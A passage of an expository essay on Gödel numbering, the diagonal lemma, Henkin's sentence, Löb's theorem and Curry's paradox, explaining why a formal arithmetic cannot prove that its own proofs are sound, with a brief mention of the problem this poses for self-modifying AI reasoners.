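# Self-referential sentences in arithmetic and the danger of a system trusting its own proofs

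## How arithmetic can speak about itself

Mathematical logicians study proofs themselves. They fix a language, some axioms and some rules for deriving one sentence from others, and ask what can and cannot be derived. Gödel (1931) found that any consistent system of this kind that covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers has sentences it can neither prove nor disprove. His method mattered as much as the result, because it showed how sentences about numbers can also be sentences about proofs, including their own proofs.

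One family of these sentences has the form "if this sentence is provable, then X", where X can be any claim, however absurd. Such a sentence is harmless by itself, but if the system also assumes that whatever it proves is true, it can prove X. Logicians have studied this effect since the 1950s, and agent theorists encountered it again when they asked how a reasoner that acts on proofs should regard its own. They have proposed withholding self-trust altogether, trusting only short proofs, or committing in advance to defy certain proofs. All of these proposals rely on a method for expressing claims about proofs within a theory of numbers.

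### Truth, proof and claims of proof

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving sentences from them. Someone who understands nothing of the subject must be able to decide whether any finite list of sentences is a proof, by checking whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules.

The standard formal system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a name for zero, a symbol s for the successor, or next number (so ss0 stands for 2), signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the logical terms "not", "if ... then", "for all" and "there is". A few axioms cover basic facts, such as that zero is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and that x + 0 = x. The rest are axioms of induction: if zero has some property, and the successor of any number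 with the property also has it, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes, checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

Logicians write PA ⊢ X for "PA proves X". This means only that some finite list of the right kind ends in X; nobody need ever have written the list down. Ordinary speech tends to run together three different claims about a sentence X:

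- X is true. The natural numbers are as X describes them.
- X is provable, PA ⊢ X. A proof of X exists.
- PA proves that X is provable, PA ⊢ □X. Here □X (read "box X") is a further sentence of arithmetic, which states that a proof of X exists, and PA proves that further sentence.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only truths about the natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, since no contradiction is true, but a consistent system can still be unsound, as a later example will show. Consistency depends on which strings of symbols the rules produce, whereas judging soundness requires comparing the sentences with the numbers themselves. An inconsistent system is useless for this subject because, in standard logic, a contradiction implies every sentence.

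### Sentences as numbers

PA's language has no words for sentences or proofs, only for numbers. Gödel's device was to give every string of symbols a number of its own. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out his scheme with small codes for the basic symbols: 1 for "0", 2 for "s", 3 for "+", 4 for "×", 5 for "=", and so on up to 12 for the first variable, x. To code a string, take the prime numbers in order, raise each to the code of the symbol in that place, and multiply. The string "0 = 0" has the symbol codes 1, 5, 1, so its number is

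2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

The coding is reversible because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way. Factoring 2430 gives the exponents 1, 5, 1, from which we can recover "0 = 0". The same method codes a whole proof, which is a list of sentences, by raising successive primes to the numbers of its successive lines. The resulting numbers are enormous (a list whose only line is "0 = 0" gets the number 2²⁴³⁰, which has more than 700 digits), but nobody has to calculate with them. They only have to exist, and the coding has to be mechanical in both directions.

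Facts about symbols now turn into facts about numbers. In this scheme the variables have the even symbol codes from 12 upward, so a number codes a variable exactly when it equals 2 raised to the power 12 + 2y for some y, which is a purely arithmetical condition. Operations on strings likewise become operations on numbers. The string "0 =" has the number 2¹ × 3⁵ = 486, and writing another "0" after it multiplies that number by 5, which gives 2430 again.

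The most important relation is "p is a proof of X". By the definition of a formal system, a mechanical procedure can decide whether a list of sentences is a proof of X. It checks that the last line is X, then checks each line against the axioms and rules. An equally mechanical test on numbers takes a number p and the number of X and returns yes or no. By a general theorem, every relation between numbers that a mechanical procedure can decide has a formula in the language of PA, and PA settles each case of it correctly. Prf(p, x) is the formula for the proof relation. If p codes a proof of X, PA proves that Prf holds of p and the number of X; otherwise, PA proves that it does not.

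The sentence □X is then short for "there is a number p such that Prf(p, ⌜X⌝)", where ⌜X⌝ is PA's numeral for the number of X, a "0" with that many copies of s in front. The notation is slightly misleading, because □X contains the numeral for X's number and not X itself. When more than one system is under discussion, a subscript on the box shows which system's proofs are meant.

We can check "p is a proof of X" in finitely many steps for any given p, but checking "there is a proof of X" requires a search with no limit. If X has a proof, the search will find it, and PA can prove that it is a proof of X. If X has no proof, PA can prove of each number that it does not code a proof of X, but may still be unable to prove that no number does.

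### What PA can prove about □

The arguments to come use three facts about the box, the derivability conditions. Each holds for all sentences X and Y.

- Theorems are provably provable: if PA ⊢ X, then PA ⊢ □X. The proof of X has some number p, and PA can check that p passes the test.
- The box passes through implications: PA ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Put a proof of X → Y and a proof of X end to end, add Y as a last line, and the result is a proof of Y.
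- Provability is itself provably provable: PA ⊢ □X → □□X. PA can carry out, in its own terms, the reasoning that justifies the step from PA ⊢ X to PA ⊢ □X.

The last condition takes the most work to verify. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that a full verification for PA takes about a dozen tedious pages. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first list of such conditions in their 1939 textbook. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb replaced it with the simpler list that is now standard, though not all authors put the conditions in the same order.

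The step from PA ⊢ X to PA ⊢ □X requires a finished proof of X. It does not give PA the sentence X → □X, which states that X is provable if it is true. That sentence is false when X is true but PA cannot prove it. The derivability conditions also provide no way to get from □X back to X. The claim □X → X, "if I prove X, then X is true", sounds more innocent than any of the conditions, but it is not one of them. It expresses self-trust about X, which logicians call reflection.

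The three conditions do not uniquely define provability. The property of being a sentence of arithmetic trivially satisfies them too, though it is clearly different from being provable. This generality is useful here because whatever follows from the conditions holds for any notion that meets them. A system can escape those conclusions by adopting another definition of proof only if that definition breaks one of the conditions.

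### A sentence that quotes itself

So far PA can express facts about sentences in general. To get a sentence about itself, the obvious idea is to write "this sentence", and PA has no such phrase. English can do without the phrase too. Take a phrase and write it after its own quotation:

'contains three words' contains three words.

That is true. Do the same with 'is French' and the result is false. Now try it with a phrase that mentions this very operation:

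'makes a long sentence when it follows its own quotation' makes a long sentence when it follows its own quotation.

The sentence just displayed is about whatever results from writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation. Doing this produces the same twenty words, so the sentence is about itself, although it contains no "this" and no label. Whether it is true depends only on what counts as long. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* prepares for the formal proof with an English sentence that has the same structure but uses "is not provable" as the property.

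In arithmetic, a formula's numeral serves as its quotation. The counterpart of writing a phrase after its quotation is replacing the free variable x in a formula with the formula's own number. For instance, the formula "x = 0" has the number 2¹² × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 4,976,640, so this substitution produces the false sentence "4,976,640 = 0". Let d(m) be the number of the sentence obtained by substituting m for the free variable in the formula with number m. A machine could carry out the substitution, so d is computable, and PA therefore has a formula Sub(x, y) for "y = d(x)". For each particular m, PA proves that d(m) is the only y for which Sub(m, y) holds.

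The diagonal lemma states that for any property A(x) expressible in arithmetic, there is a sentence S with PA ⊢ S ↔ A(⌜S⌝). In words, S is provably equivalent to "S has property A". The proof below follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, with simpler notation.

1. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that Sub(x, y) and A(y)". It amounts to "d(x) has the property A", and it plays the part of the phrase about following one's own quotation.
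2. B(x) is a formula like any other, so it has a number. Call it k.
3. Let S be the sentence B(k), which results from putting the numeral for k in place of x. Written out, S is "there is a y such that Sub(k, y) and A(y)".
4. Work out d(k). By definition it is the number of the sentence one gets by substituting k into the formula with number k. That formula is B(x), so the sentence is B(k), which is S. Hence d(k) is the number of S, and PA can prove that the only y with Sub(k, y) is ⌜S⌝.
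5. Inside PA, therefore, S is equivalent to "there is a y such that y = ⌜S⌝ and A(y)", and this shortens to A(⌜S⌝).

The construction is not circular. The number k is the code of B(x), which is defined before S, and S contains the numeral for k, not the numeral for its own code. Under the usual codings, S could not contain the numeral for its own code, because that numeral would be longer than S. *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* notes that the diagonal sentence refers to itself by description and not by name.

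The lemma provides a provable equivalence between S and A(⌜S⌝), which guarantees that they are true or false together. It does not make them the same sentence or give them the same meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises taking the phrase "says of itself" with a grain of salt. The arguments about self-trust need only the equivalence, so they hold whether or not S is "really" about itself.

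### Why a ban on self-reference does not help

Halbach (2023) points out in *Diagonalization* that many self-referential sentences are harmless, such as one that correctly counts its own occurrences of the letter c. People who meet the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") often blame self-reference and conclude that a language should forbid it. But Halbach adds that weak arithmetical axioms that nobody seriously doubts produce self-reference without labels or the word "this".

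Self-referential sentences cannot be banned by their symbols or grammar. The sentence S contains only zero, successor, addition, multiplication, equality and the logical signs, combined by the same rules as any statement about primes. A more sophisticated filter could not pick out exactly the self-referential sentences either. *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* (Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye, 2023) cites a result that, for any formula A(x), no mechanical procedure can decide which sentences are provably equivalent to the statement that they themselves have the property A.

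One can deny that the liar sentence exists in arithmetic, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic expresses arithmetical truth, so the diagonal lemma can't be applied to truth. This reply doesn't work for the box, whose existence follows from the fact that a machine can check proofs. To avoid the construction, one would have to weaken the arithmetic itself. A theory of addition alone is too weak for it, and is complete, meaning that it proves or disproves every sentence in its language. But such a theory leaves out most of what people want from arithmetic.

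### "I am not provable"

Gödel applied the construction to the property of being unprovable. The result is a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, which informally means "I am not provable".

Suppose PA proved G. PA can prove that each of its theorems is provable, so it would prove □G. By the equivalence it would also prove ¬G, and would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G amounts to the claim that no proof of G exists, G is then true. If PA is sound, it does not prove ¬G either, since ¬G is false. The first two of the three claims about a sentence, that it is true and that it is provable, are therefore not equivalent.

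Arithmetic can also express consistency. Let ⊥ stand for a false sentence such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥, so the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. Likewise, no consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, however strong its other axioms are.

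A system's proof of its own consistency would be worth little anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem matters more when one system is used to prove another consistent. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of powerful theories by modest, finitary means, but if a powerful theory cannot prove its own consistency, no part of that theory can prove it either. The theorem also limits self-trust. In classical logic, ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". This is self-trust about a single sentence, one that PA already refutes, and PA cannot prove even this implication.

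The theorem also supplies the promised example of a system that is consistent but not sound. The example is PA with □⊥ added as a new axiom, with □ still meaning provability in PA. If this enlarged system led to a contradiction, PA could prove ¬□⊥, which the second theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So the enlarged system is consistent if PA is. Yet it proves that PA proves 0 = 1, which is false. Every proof in PA is also a proof in the enlarged system, so the enlarged system also proves the false statement that it is itself inconsistent. A system can therefore prove that it has a proof of a statement when it has none. For PA itself, the step from PA ⊢ □X to PA ⊢ X is safe because PA is sound, but we have to justify that soundness from outside PA.

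### "I am provable"

Applied to provability instead of unprovability, the lemma yields a sentence H with PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, informally "I am provable". In 1952, Leon Henkin asked in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether this sentence is provable or undecided in the system. The reasoning that settled Gödel's sentence does not settle this one. H is true if it is provable and false if it is not, so both answers seem consistent.

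Henkin's own wording was more careful than the slogan. He asked about a formula with a certain number q which expresses that the formula with number q is provable. Halbach and Visser observe in *The Henkin Sentence* that he did not mention self-reference. The question would have been trivial if he had required only that PA prove the sentence equivalent to its own provability, since "0 = 0" meets that condition. PA proves "0 = 0" and also proves that it is provable, so it proves the two equivalent. Halbach and Visser also suggest why he never asked whether the system might refute H. If it did, it would prove that some sentence has no proof, and hence that the system is consistent, which would contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

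Georg Kreisel gave the first reply in 1953, which was that the answer depends on how one expresses provability. Henkin himself gave a simplified example. Let t be a term that names the sentence "t ≠ t, and t is provable", and define a new property, "x differs from t, and x is provable". This property picks out exactly the provable sentences, because it excludes only the sentence that t names, which is refutable anyway. Applying the property to t gives the very sentence that t names, so that sentence would count as asserting its own provability. But PA refutes it, since t ≠ t is absurd.

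Henkin rejected this answer in a 1954 review, arguing that Kreisel's formulas pick out the right sentences without expressing provability, and that the case of the straightforward formula, "there is a proof of x", remained open. Grabmayr and colleagues partly side with him. They class the refutable sentence as an accident of a contrived definition, and show that a systematic diagonal construction applied to the same odd property gives a provable sentence instead. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that the sentence built from the straightforward formula is provable.

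## How a self-referential sentence yields an unwanted conclusion

Löb's method settles much more than Henkin's question, and its general form strikes many people as wrong at first. A post on the forum LessWrong, mainly about game players who cooperate by proving things about each other, introduced it with the example of a watch salesman. He tells a customer that if he says his watches are genuine, then they are genuine. When the customer asks whether they are genuine, he says yes. The post's point was that someone who vouches for his own word on a claim will also make that claim.

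One commenter was confident that he would never tell anyone that 2 + 2 = 3. In logic, an "if ... then" statement with a false first part counts as true, so he could safely say "if I tell you that 2 + 2 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 3". He protested that Löb's theorem seemed to turn this harmless remark into an assertion that 2 + 2 = 3, which he had not made.

The post's author answered that he had understood implication correctly, but that the result still holds for formal systems. A mind that trusts itself blindly can get "hacked", the author wrote, by a sentence L that amounts to "if you think L is true, then A", where A is any statement. If you thought L was true, you would also think A, and since you trust yourself, A would be true. This is what L claims, so you conclude that L is true, and A follows. The argument sounds like a trick when put in words, and it is hard to tell which step to object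 to, but it has only one questionable line when written out in arithmetic.

### The derivation in PA

Let X be the sentence "2 + 2 = 3". The diagonal lemma, applied to the property "if x is provable, then 2 + 2 = 3", gives a Löb sentence L, which is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then X".

1. L ↔ (□L → X). The diagonal lemma supplies this.
2. □L → □(□L → X). By line 1, PA proves that L implies □L → X. That implication is therefore provably provable, and the box passes through it.
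3. □L → (□□L → □X). The box passes through the inner implication of line 2.
4. □L → □□L. Provability is itself provably provable.
5. □L → □X. This combines lines 3 and 4.
6. □X → X. This is self-trust about X. **PA does not supply this line.**
7. □L → X. This combines lines 5 and 6.
8. L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □L. Line 8 gave a proof of L, and theorems are provably provable.
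10. X. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

PA proves the first five lines for any sentence X, and they are harmless. When X is 2 + 2 = 3, line 5 states that if L is provable, so is 2 + 2 = 3. This conditional is true because neither sentence is provable. Only line 6 goes from the existence of a proof of X to X itself. Given line 6, the remaining lines need only ordinary logic and the derivability conditions.

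Without line 6, PA cannot prove L, assuming that PA is consistent. If PA proved L, it would also prove □L and, by line 1, □L → X, and so it would prove 2 + 2 = 3. L is therefore true, since it is a conditional whose first part is false. The commenter was right about conditionals, and the same point applies to line 6. PA never proves 2 + 2 = 3, so "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 3" is true. But the derivation needs PA to prove line 6, and the truth of line 6 does not ensure that PA can prove it.

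To prove this by the commenter's own reasoning, PA would first have to prove that it never proves 2 + 2 = 3. Another participant in the exchange explained why a person can be sure of never asserting that 2 + 2 = 3, while PA cannot prove the same about itself. People sometimes contradict themselves without concluding that 2 + 2 = 3, so a person can rule out that conclusion without claiming to be perfectly consistent. In a formal system with classical logic, any contradiction leads to a proof of 2 + 2 = 3. If PA proved that it never proves 2 + 2 = 3, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

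The unwanted conclusion does not depend on the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. Another participant noted that Löb's theorem also holds in minimal logic, which lacks that rule. The ten lines do not use the rule either, since they contain only "if ... then" and the box, with no negation.

The Löb sentence is also less exotic than its construction suggests, because line 5 has a converse. If PA proves X, then it proves "if L is provable, then X", since anything implies a theorem, and so it proves L. PA can reproduce this reasoning, which gives □X → □L. Together with line 5, this means that PA proves □L and □X equivalent, so we may write □X for □L on the right of line 1. The result is

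L ↔ (□X → X).

The Löb sentence L for X is provably equivalent to self-trust about X, which contains no self-reference. Even a filter that caught every sentence built like L would therefore not protect a system that accepts self-trust about X, because that system has already accepted an equivalent of L.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if a system proves □X → X, where □X means that the system proves X, then it proves X. The ten lines prove this for PA, where the hypothesis is that PA proves line 6 and the conclusion is line 10. The same argument works for any system that satisfies the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma.

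The theorem applies only to what a system proves about its own proofs. The reply in the LessWrong exchange stated it too broadly, for any system that contains PA and proves that a statement is true if PA proves it. A stronger system can prove that PA is consistent, and hence that if PA proves 2 + 2 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 3, without itself proving 2 + 2 = 3. For such a system, the derivation stops at line 9, because line 8 proves L in the stronger system, but □L requires a proof in PA.

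Löb presented the result at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in 1954. His first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and he credited the referee with suggesting the general theorem. Halbach and Visser found that the referee was Henkin, who had asked the question Löb was answering. Visser had asked Kreisel, who thought it must have been Henkin, and Henkin later confirmed it.

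Henkin's sentence H is constructed so that PA proves H ↔ □H. PA therefore proves half of this equivalence, □H → H, which is self-trust about H. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves H. This answers Henkin's question, since it shows that the sentence that amounts to "I am provable" is provable and true. The argument uses only the equivalence, so it applies to every sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability.

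Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where X is the false sentence ⊥, for which self-trust amounts to consistency. If PA proved □⊥ → ⊥, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥ and be inconsistent. Gödel came close to the general point in 1933. Halbach and Visser recount that, in a short paper on a logic of the word "provable", he remarked that no formal system containing arithmetic can prove all its claims of self-trust, because proving the one about 0 ≠ 0 would amount to proving consistency. His argument covers self-trust about a refutable sentence, while Löb's extends to every sentence that the system does not already prove.

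Conversely, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves □X → X, and add ¬X to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□X, which means that PA has no proof of X. If PA has no proof of X, adding ¬X cannot produce a contradiction, because deriving a contradiction from ¬X would prove X. PA can prove this implication, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Therefore ¬X leads to a contradiction in PA, and PA proves X. This proof doesn't use a Löb sentence, though the proof of Gödel's theorem uses a self-referential sentence.

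Löb's theorem strictly limits a system's trust in its own proofs. By the contrapositive of the theorem, if PA does not prove X, it does not prove □X → X either. If PA does prove X, □X → X follows trivially. PA therefore proves □X → X for exactly the sentences X that it proves, and for those sentences the assurance that a proof of X would be correct adds nothing.

The limit applies to true sentences as well as false ones. The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about colourings of finite sets, is true but has no proof in PA. So PA cannot prove even that the theorem would be true if PA proved it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is still undecided. Yudkowsky (2020) points out in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* that a proof in PA of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then it is correct" would be enough to prove the conjecture,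 although the conditional might seem much easier to prove.

### Assuming self-trust and proving it

The blog post that accompanied the cartoon, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, set its readers a puzzle about how far the theorem reaches. It relies on the deduction theorem, a standard result of logic. If a system can prove F once we add H as an assumption, then it can prove H → F without the assumption. Now Löb's theorem seems to tell us that, given □C → C, we can prove C. The deduction theorem then gives

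(□C → C) → C

for every sentence C. Suppose that C has no proof. Then □C → C is true, because its first part is false, and so C is true. Every unprovable sentence would be true, including 2 = 1.

Several readers objected that Löb's theorem requires a proof of □C → C, not just the assumption of it. This is correct, but Yudkowsky wanted to know which step of the proof fails. One reader identified it as the step in the cartoon's ten-step proof that puts a box in front of a line that depends on the assumption. This is line 9 in the derivation above. If self-trust about X is only an assumption, lines 7 and 8 still follow, but they prove L only in PA plus the assumption, while □L means that L is provable in PA alone. Line 9 therefore doesn't follow, because the rule that theorems are provably provable applies only to what PA proves without the assumption.

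PA does prove a version with more boxes, □(□X → X) → □X, which is Löb's theorem stated inside the system. Halbach and Visser derive this implication, here called A, by applying Löb's theorem to A itself.

1. Assume □A and □(□X → X).
2. The second assumption is itself provable if it holds, so □□(□X → X).
3. The box passes through A, and this gives □□X.
4. The box passes through □X → X, and this gives □X.

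So □(□X → X) implies □X under the assumption □A, and this implication is A. PA therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A.

The version from the puzzle, (□C → C) → C, cannot be a theorem if PA is sound. Substituting ⊥ for C gives (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥, the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

A system proves the unwanted conclusion, 2 + 2 = 3, only if self-trust is one of its theorems, either because the system derived it or because someone added it as an axiom. A system can assume self-trust as a hypothesis, derive consequences from it, and then discard it without proving 2 + 2 = 3.

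### Curry's paradox

At the end of his paper, again at the referee's suggestion, Löb applied the method to ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then so is A. But that is what B states, so B is true, and therefore so is A. The argument works for any A. The American logician Haskell Curry had published a paradox of this kind in 1942, and it is usually called Curry's paradox. Yudkowsky uses the version "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists".

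To compare this with the arithmetical derivation, let TX mean "X is true" and let C be a sentence equivalent to "if C is true, then X". Under the naive principle of truth, a sentence is true if and only if things are as it states, so TX ↔ X for every sentence X. The lines below keep their numbers from the derivation.

| Line | With provability | With naive truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → X), by the diagonal lemma | C ↔ (TC → X), by self-reference |
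| 5 | □L → □X, by the derivability conditions | TC → TX, by the principle of truth |
| 6 | □X → X, which PA lacks | TX → X, half of the principle of truth |
| 7 | □L → X, if line 6 holds | TC → X |
| 8 | L | C |
| 9 | □L, because L has a proof | TC, the other half of the principle |
| 10 | X | X |

The two columns differ in line 6. The naive principle allows the step from "X is true" to X, so the argument in the right-hand column proves that Santa Claus exists. The argument in the left-hand column stops there unless PA proves self-trust about X. Löb observed that the paradox does not use the word "not", which the more famous liar sentence needs. Curry's argument can therefore test for inconsistency even in formal systems that have no sign for negation.

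Most logicians conclude that the fault lies in the naive principle of truth rather than in the logic. The philosopher Graham Priest explains their reasoning in an essay for the review Inference (2021). Both columns use the same logical moves, and mathematicians accept Löb's proof, so the problem must come from what is special to truth. Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate only for sentences in the languages below it. Curry's argument can also be used to prove Tarski's result that arithmetic has no formula for its own truth. If PA proved the naive principle for some formula T, it would also prove 2 + 2 = 3.

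Priest is not satisfied with this diagnosis. Its defenders think some instances of the naive principle of truth fail, whereas every instance of □X → X is true if PA is sound, even though PA cannot prove them all. In ordinary mathematical speech, "prove" means something like "establish", and whatever has been established is true. Gödel's sentence becomes a paradox under this informal notion. If someone could prove "this sentence is not provable", the sentence would be true, and so not provable. Hence it is not provable, and we have just proved it. The first step, from provability to truth, relies on self-trust, and PA avoids the contradiction only because it lacks that step.

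Priest would rather keep self-trust and change the logic. The derivation also depends on modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from A and A → B, and on contraction, which reduces "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B". He reports that there are arithmetics where modus ponens does not hold in general, and which prove every truth about the natural numbers and every instance of □X → X without proving every sentence. They prove some contradictions, including both Gödel's sentence G and its negation, but in their logic a contradiction does not imply every other sentence. It is unknown whether they prove Henkin's sentence.

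These systems show that, under some logics, self-trust does not lead to every conclusion. But they are not much help to a reasoner who wants to rely on its proofs, because it would accept some sentences together with their negations and could not always infer B from A and A → B. Anyone who keeps classical logic and the derivability conditions must give up line 6 for every X that the system does not already prove.

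### Asserting one's own soundness

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* summarizes the result with the often-repeated remark that "a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". It adds that this may be a problem for self-modifying AI systems, which would have to trust a proof system like their own.

The cartoon explains why anyone would want such an assertion. People trust PA because nothing it has proved so far has turned out false, but this is only an inference from past cases. If PA itself proved that its proofs are reliable, people would seem to have a stronger reason to trust it. PA has no formula for truth, so it cannot state "everything I prove is true" in a single sentence. The closest it can come is a separate claim □X → X for each sentence X. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves all these claims also proves every X, and is therefore inconsistent.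 Yudkowsky also considers whether PA might prove only that its results in simple addition are reliable. This would still include the claim "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", and by Löb's theorem, if PA proves that claim, it also proves 1 + 2 = 5.

The March 2023 LessWrong post *Why do the Sequences say that "Löb's Theorem shows that a mathematical ..."?* questions the remark in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected blog posts, because the theorem does not directly state it. The doubt has some basis. The word "becoming" suggests that adding the claims to a consistent system would make it inconsistent, but whether that happens depends on which system's provability □ refers to. We can add every claim □X → X to PA as a new axiom, with □ still meaning provability in PA. If PA is sound, all the new axioms are true and the enlarged system is consistent. But this system asserts the soundness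 of PA, not its own, since its proofs may use the new axioms and □ does not cover those proofs. We can also use the diagonal method to define a system whose new axioms refer to provability in that same system, including the new axioms. By Löb's theorem, this system proves 2 + 2 = 3. The remark is therefore correct if "own" is read strictly.

Another LessWrong post, *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness*, treats the result as the counterpart of Gödel's second theorem. That is true, but Löb's theorem shows more. Gödel's theorem already rules out a proof of soundness, through the single instance about ⊥. Löb's theorem covers each instance separately, and it shows that self-trust can go wrong without any contradiction. For example, a system could consist of PA and one extra axiom, "if I prove Goldbach's conjecture, then it is true". The axiom seems to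 commit its designer to very little, but it lets the system prove Goldbach's conjecture in ten lines that never mention a prime number, whether or not the conjecture is true.

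## First view: the system should never assert that its own proofs are right

The LessWrong post with the watch salesman, *intuitive cooperation*, also has a more reliable character called Shady, whom the players consult about each other's moves. Shady has never told anyone anything false, and he is careful not to make strong claims about his own honesty. The usual answer from logic is that a formal system should be like Shady. On this view, the mistake in the derivation is line 6, the claim □X → X, rather than the Löb sentence. PA has a Löb sentence for every X, and this causes no problem because PA proves □X → X only in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the "trivial case", where it already proves X. *Löb's theorem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, also describes the difficulty as a problem of self-trust.

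□X states only that a number with a certain arithmetical property exists. Self-trust seems compulsory partly because people read □ as "I know that". In most logics of knowledge, "if one knows A, then A is true" is a basic principle, because a false belief isn't knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as misguided to compare the strength of provability and knowledge or to combine them in one logic.

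Adding more mathematics to PA does not bring it any closer to proving its own soundness. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that a small logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb, captures everything PA can prove about □ in general terms, using only the box and connectives such as "not" and "if ... then". GL does not prove □A → A. Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, point out that much stronger theories have exactly the same logic of provability, including the standard set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of their work. This holds as long as the theory does not prove false claims that some number passes a mechanical test.

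### What refusing the Löb sentence amounts to

Since the Löb sentence L is provably equivalent to □X → X, a system that does not prove one does not prove the other. The connection is in fact closer than that, because PA also proves

(□X → X) ↔ (□(□X → X) → X).

PA proves that □X → X is equivalent to □(□X → X) → X. For the left-to-right direction, suppose □X → X, and suppose this is provable. By Löb's theorem stated inside PA, X is then provable, and so X holds. For the right-to-left direction, suppose □(□X → X) → X and □X. Since X is provable, so is the weaker □X → X, and therefore X holds. Self-trust about X is thus provably equivalent to "if this claim is provable, then X", so □X → X is a Löb sentence for X that can be written down without the diagonal lemma.

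This is an instance of the fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. If an equivalence such as "p ↔ (□p → X)" describes a sentence p in terms of itself, and p occurs on the right only inside boxes, then some sentence without self-reference satisfies the equivalence. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* stresses that the theorem comes with an explicit procedure for finding that sentence. Any two solutions are also provably equivalent, and *A primer on provability logic* notes that this covers every solution in the language of arithmetic, however it was constructed. All Löb sentences for X are therefore equivalent to self-trust about X.

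The condition about boxes matters because, without the box, the equivalence would be C ↔ (C → X), and X would follow by ordinary logic, as in Curry's paradox. PA proves such an equivalence for some sentence C only when it already proves X.

When X is 2 + 2 = 3, PA refutes X, so □X → X reduces to ¬□X, which says that PA does not prove 2 + 2 = 3. PA also proves that 2 + 2 = 3 and 0 = 1 imply each other, so it can prove that if either is provable, both are. L is therefore provably equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Gödel's sentence G is also provably equivalent to ¬□⊥, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this as its example of the fixed point theorem. So L and G are equivalent, although L seems to lead to a false conclusion and G seems to say only that it has no proof. If PA is consistent, L is true and PA does not prove it.

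Shady has the same problem. A player wants to know whether Bob will cooperate with a rock that always defects. Bob cooperates only if Shady tells him that his opponent will, so to answer the player, Shady would have to say that he will never tell Bob that the rock will cooperate. This is true, but it has the form ¬□X, where X is obviously false. By Löb's theorem, if Shady asserted it, he would also assert X. He has to leave the question unanswered, even if the answer would help the player.

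### Admitting, denying and doing neither

Viliam, the commenter who was sure he would never assert 2 + 2 = 3, also described a more serious worry. He wrote that a self-referential statement can be about him, such as "If Viliam says I am correct, then 2 + 2 = 3". If he avoids or denies the statement, he never says that it is correct, so it is true. He thought his only other option was to admit it, which would mean admitting that 2 + 2 = 3. He added that the argument did not really convince him, because he could not picture how he would come to say that the statement was true.

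His doubt was justified. L is true if PA does not prove it, but a system need not prove every true sentence, and PA leaves many truths unproved. Viliam feels that he has to admit the statement because he can see that it is true, and he sees this by relying on the fact that he will not assert it. To take the corresponding step, PA would have to prove ¬□X, and therefore its own consistency. He also imagined that the statement might come with a step-by-step proof that he would have to accept, but if PA is consistent, no such proof of L exists in PA.

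PA can fail to prove L without proving ¬L. The sentence ¬L is equivalent to □⊥, the claim that PA is inconsistent. This claim is false, so PA, being sound, does not prove it. PA therefore proves neither L nor ¬L, and no contradiction results.

### Two other suspects

Someone may still feel that a sentence built to talk about itself must be the culprit. But the proof of Löb's theorem from Gödel's second theorem, which adds ¬X to PA as an axiom, does without the Löb sentence. It also shows what self-trust about X claims. The enlarged system, PA + ¬X, is inconsistent exactly when PA proves X. PA can verify this, so it proves that ¬□X is equivalent to the consistency of PA + ¬X. The claim □X → X is logically equivalent to ¬X → ¬□X, which we can now read as

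if X is false, then PA + ¬X is consistent.

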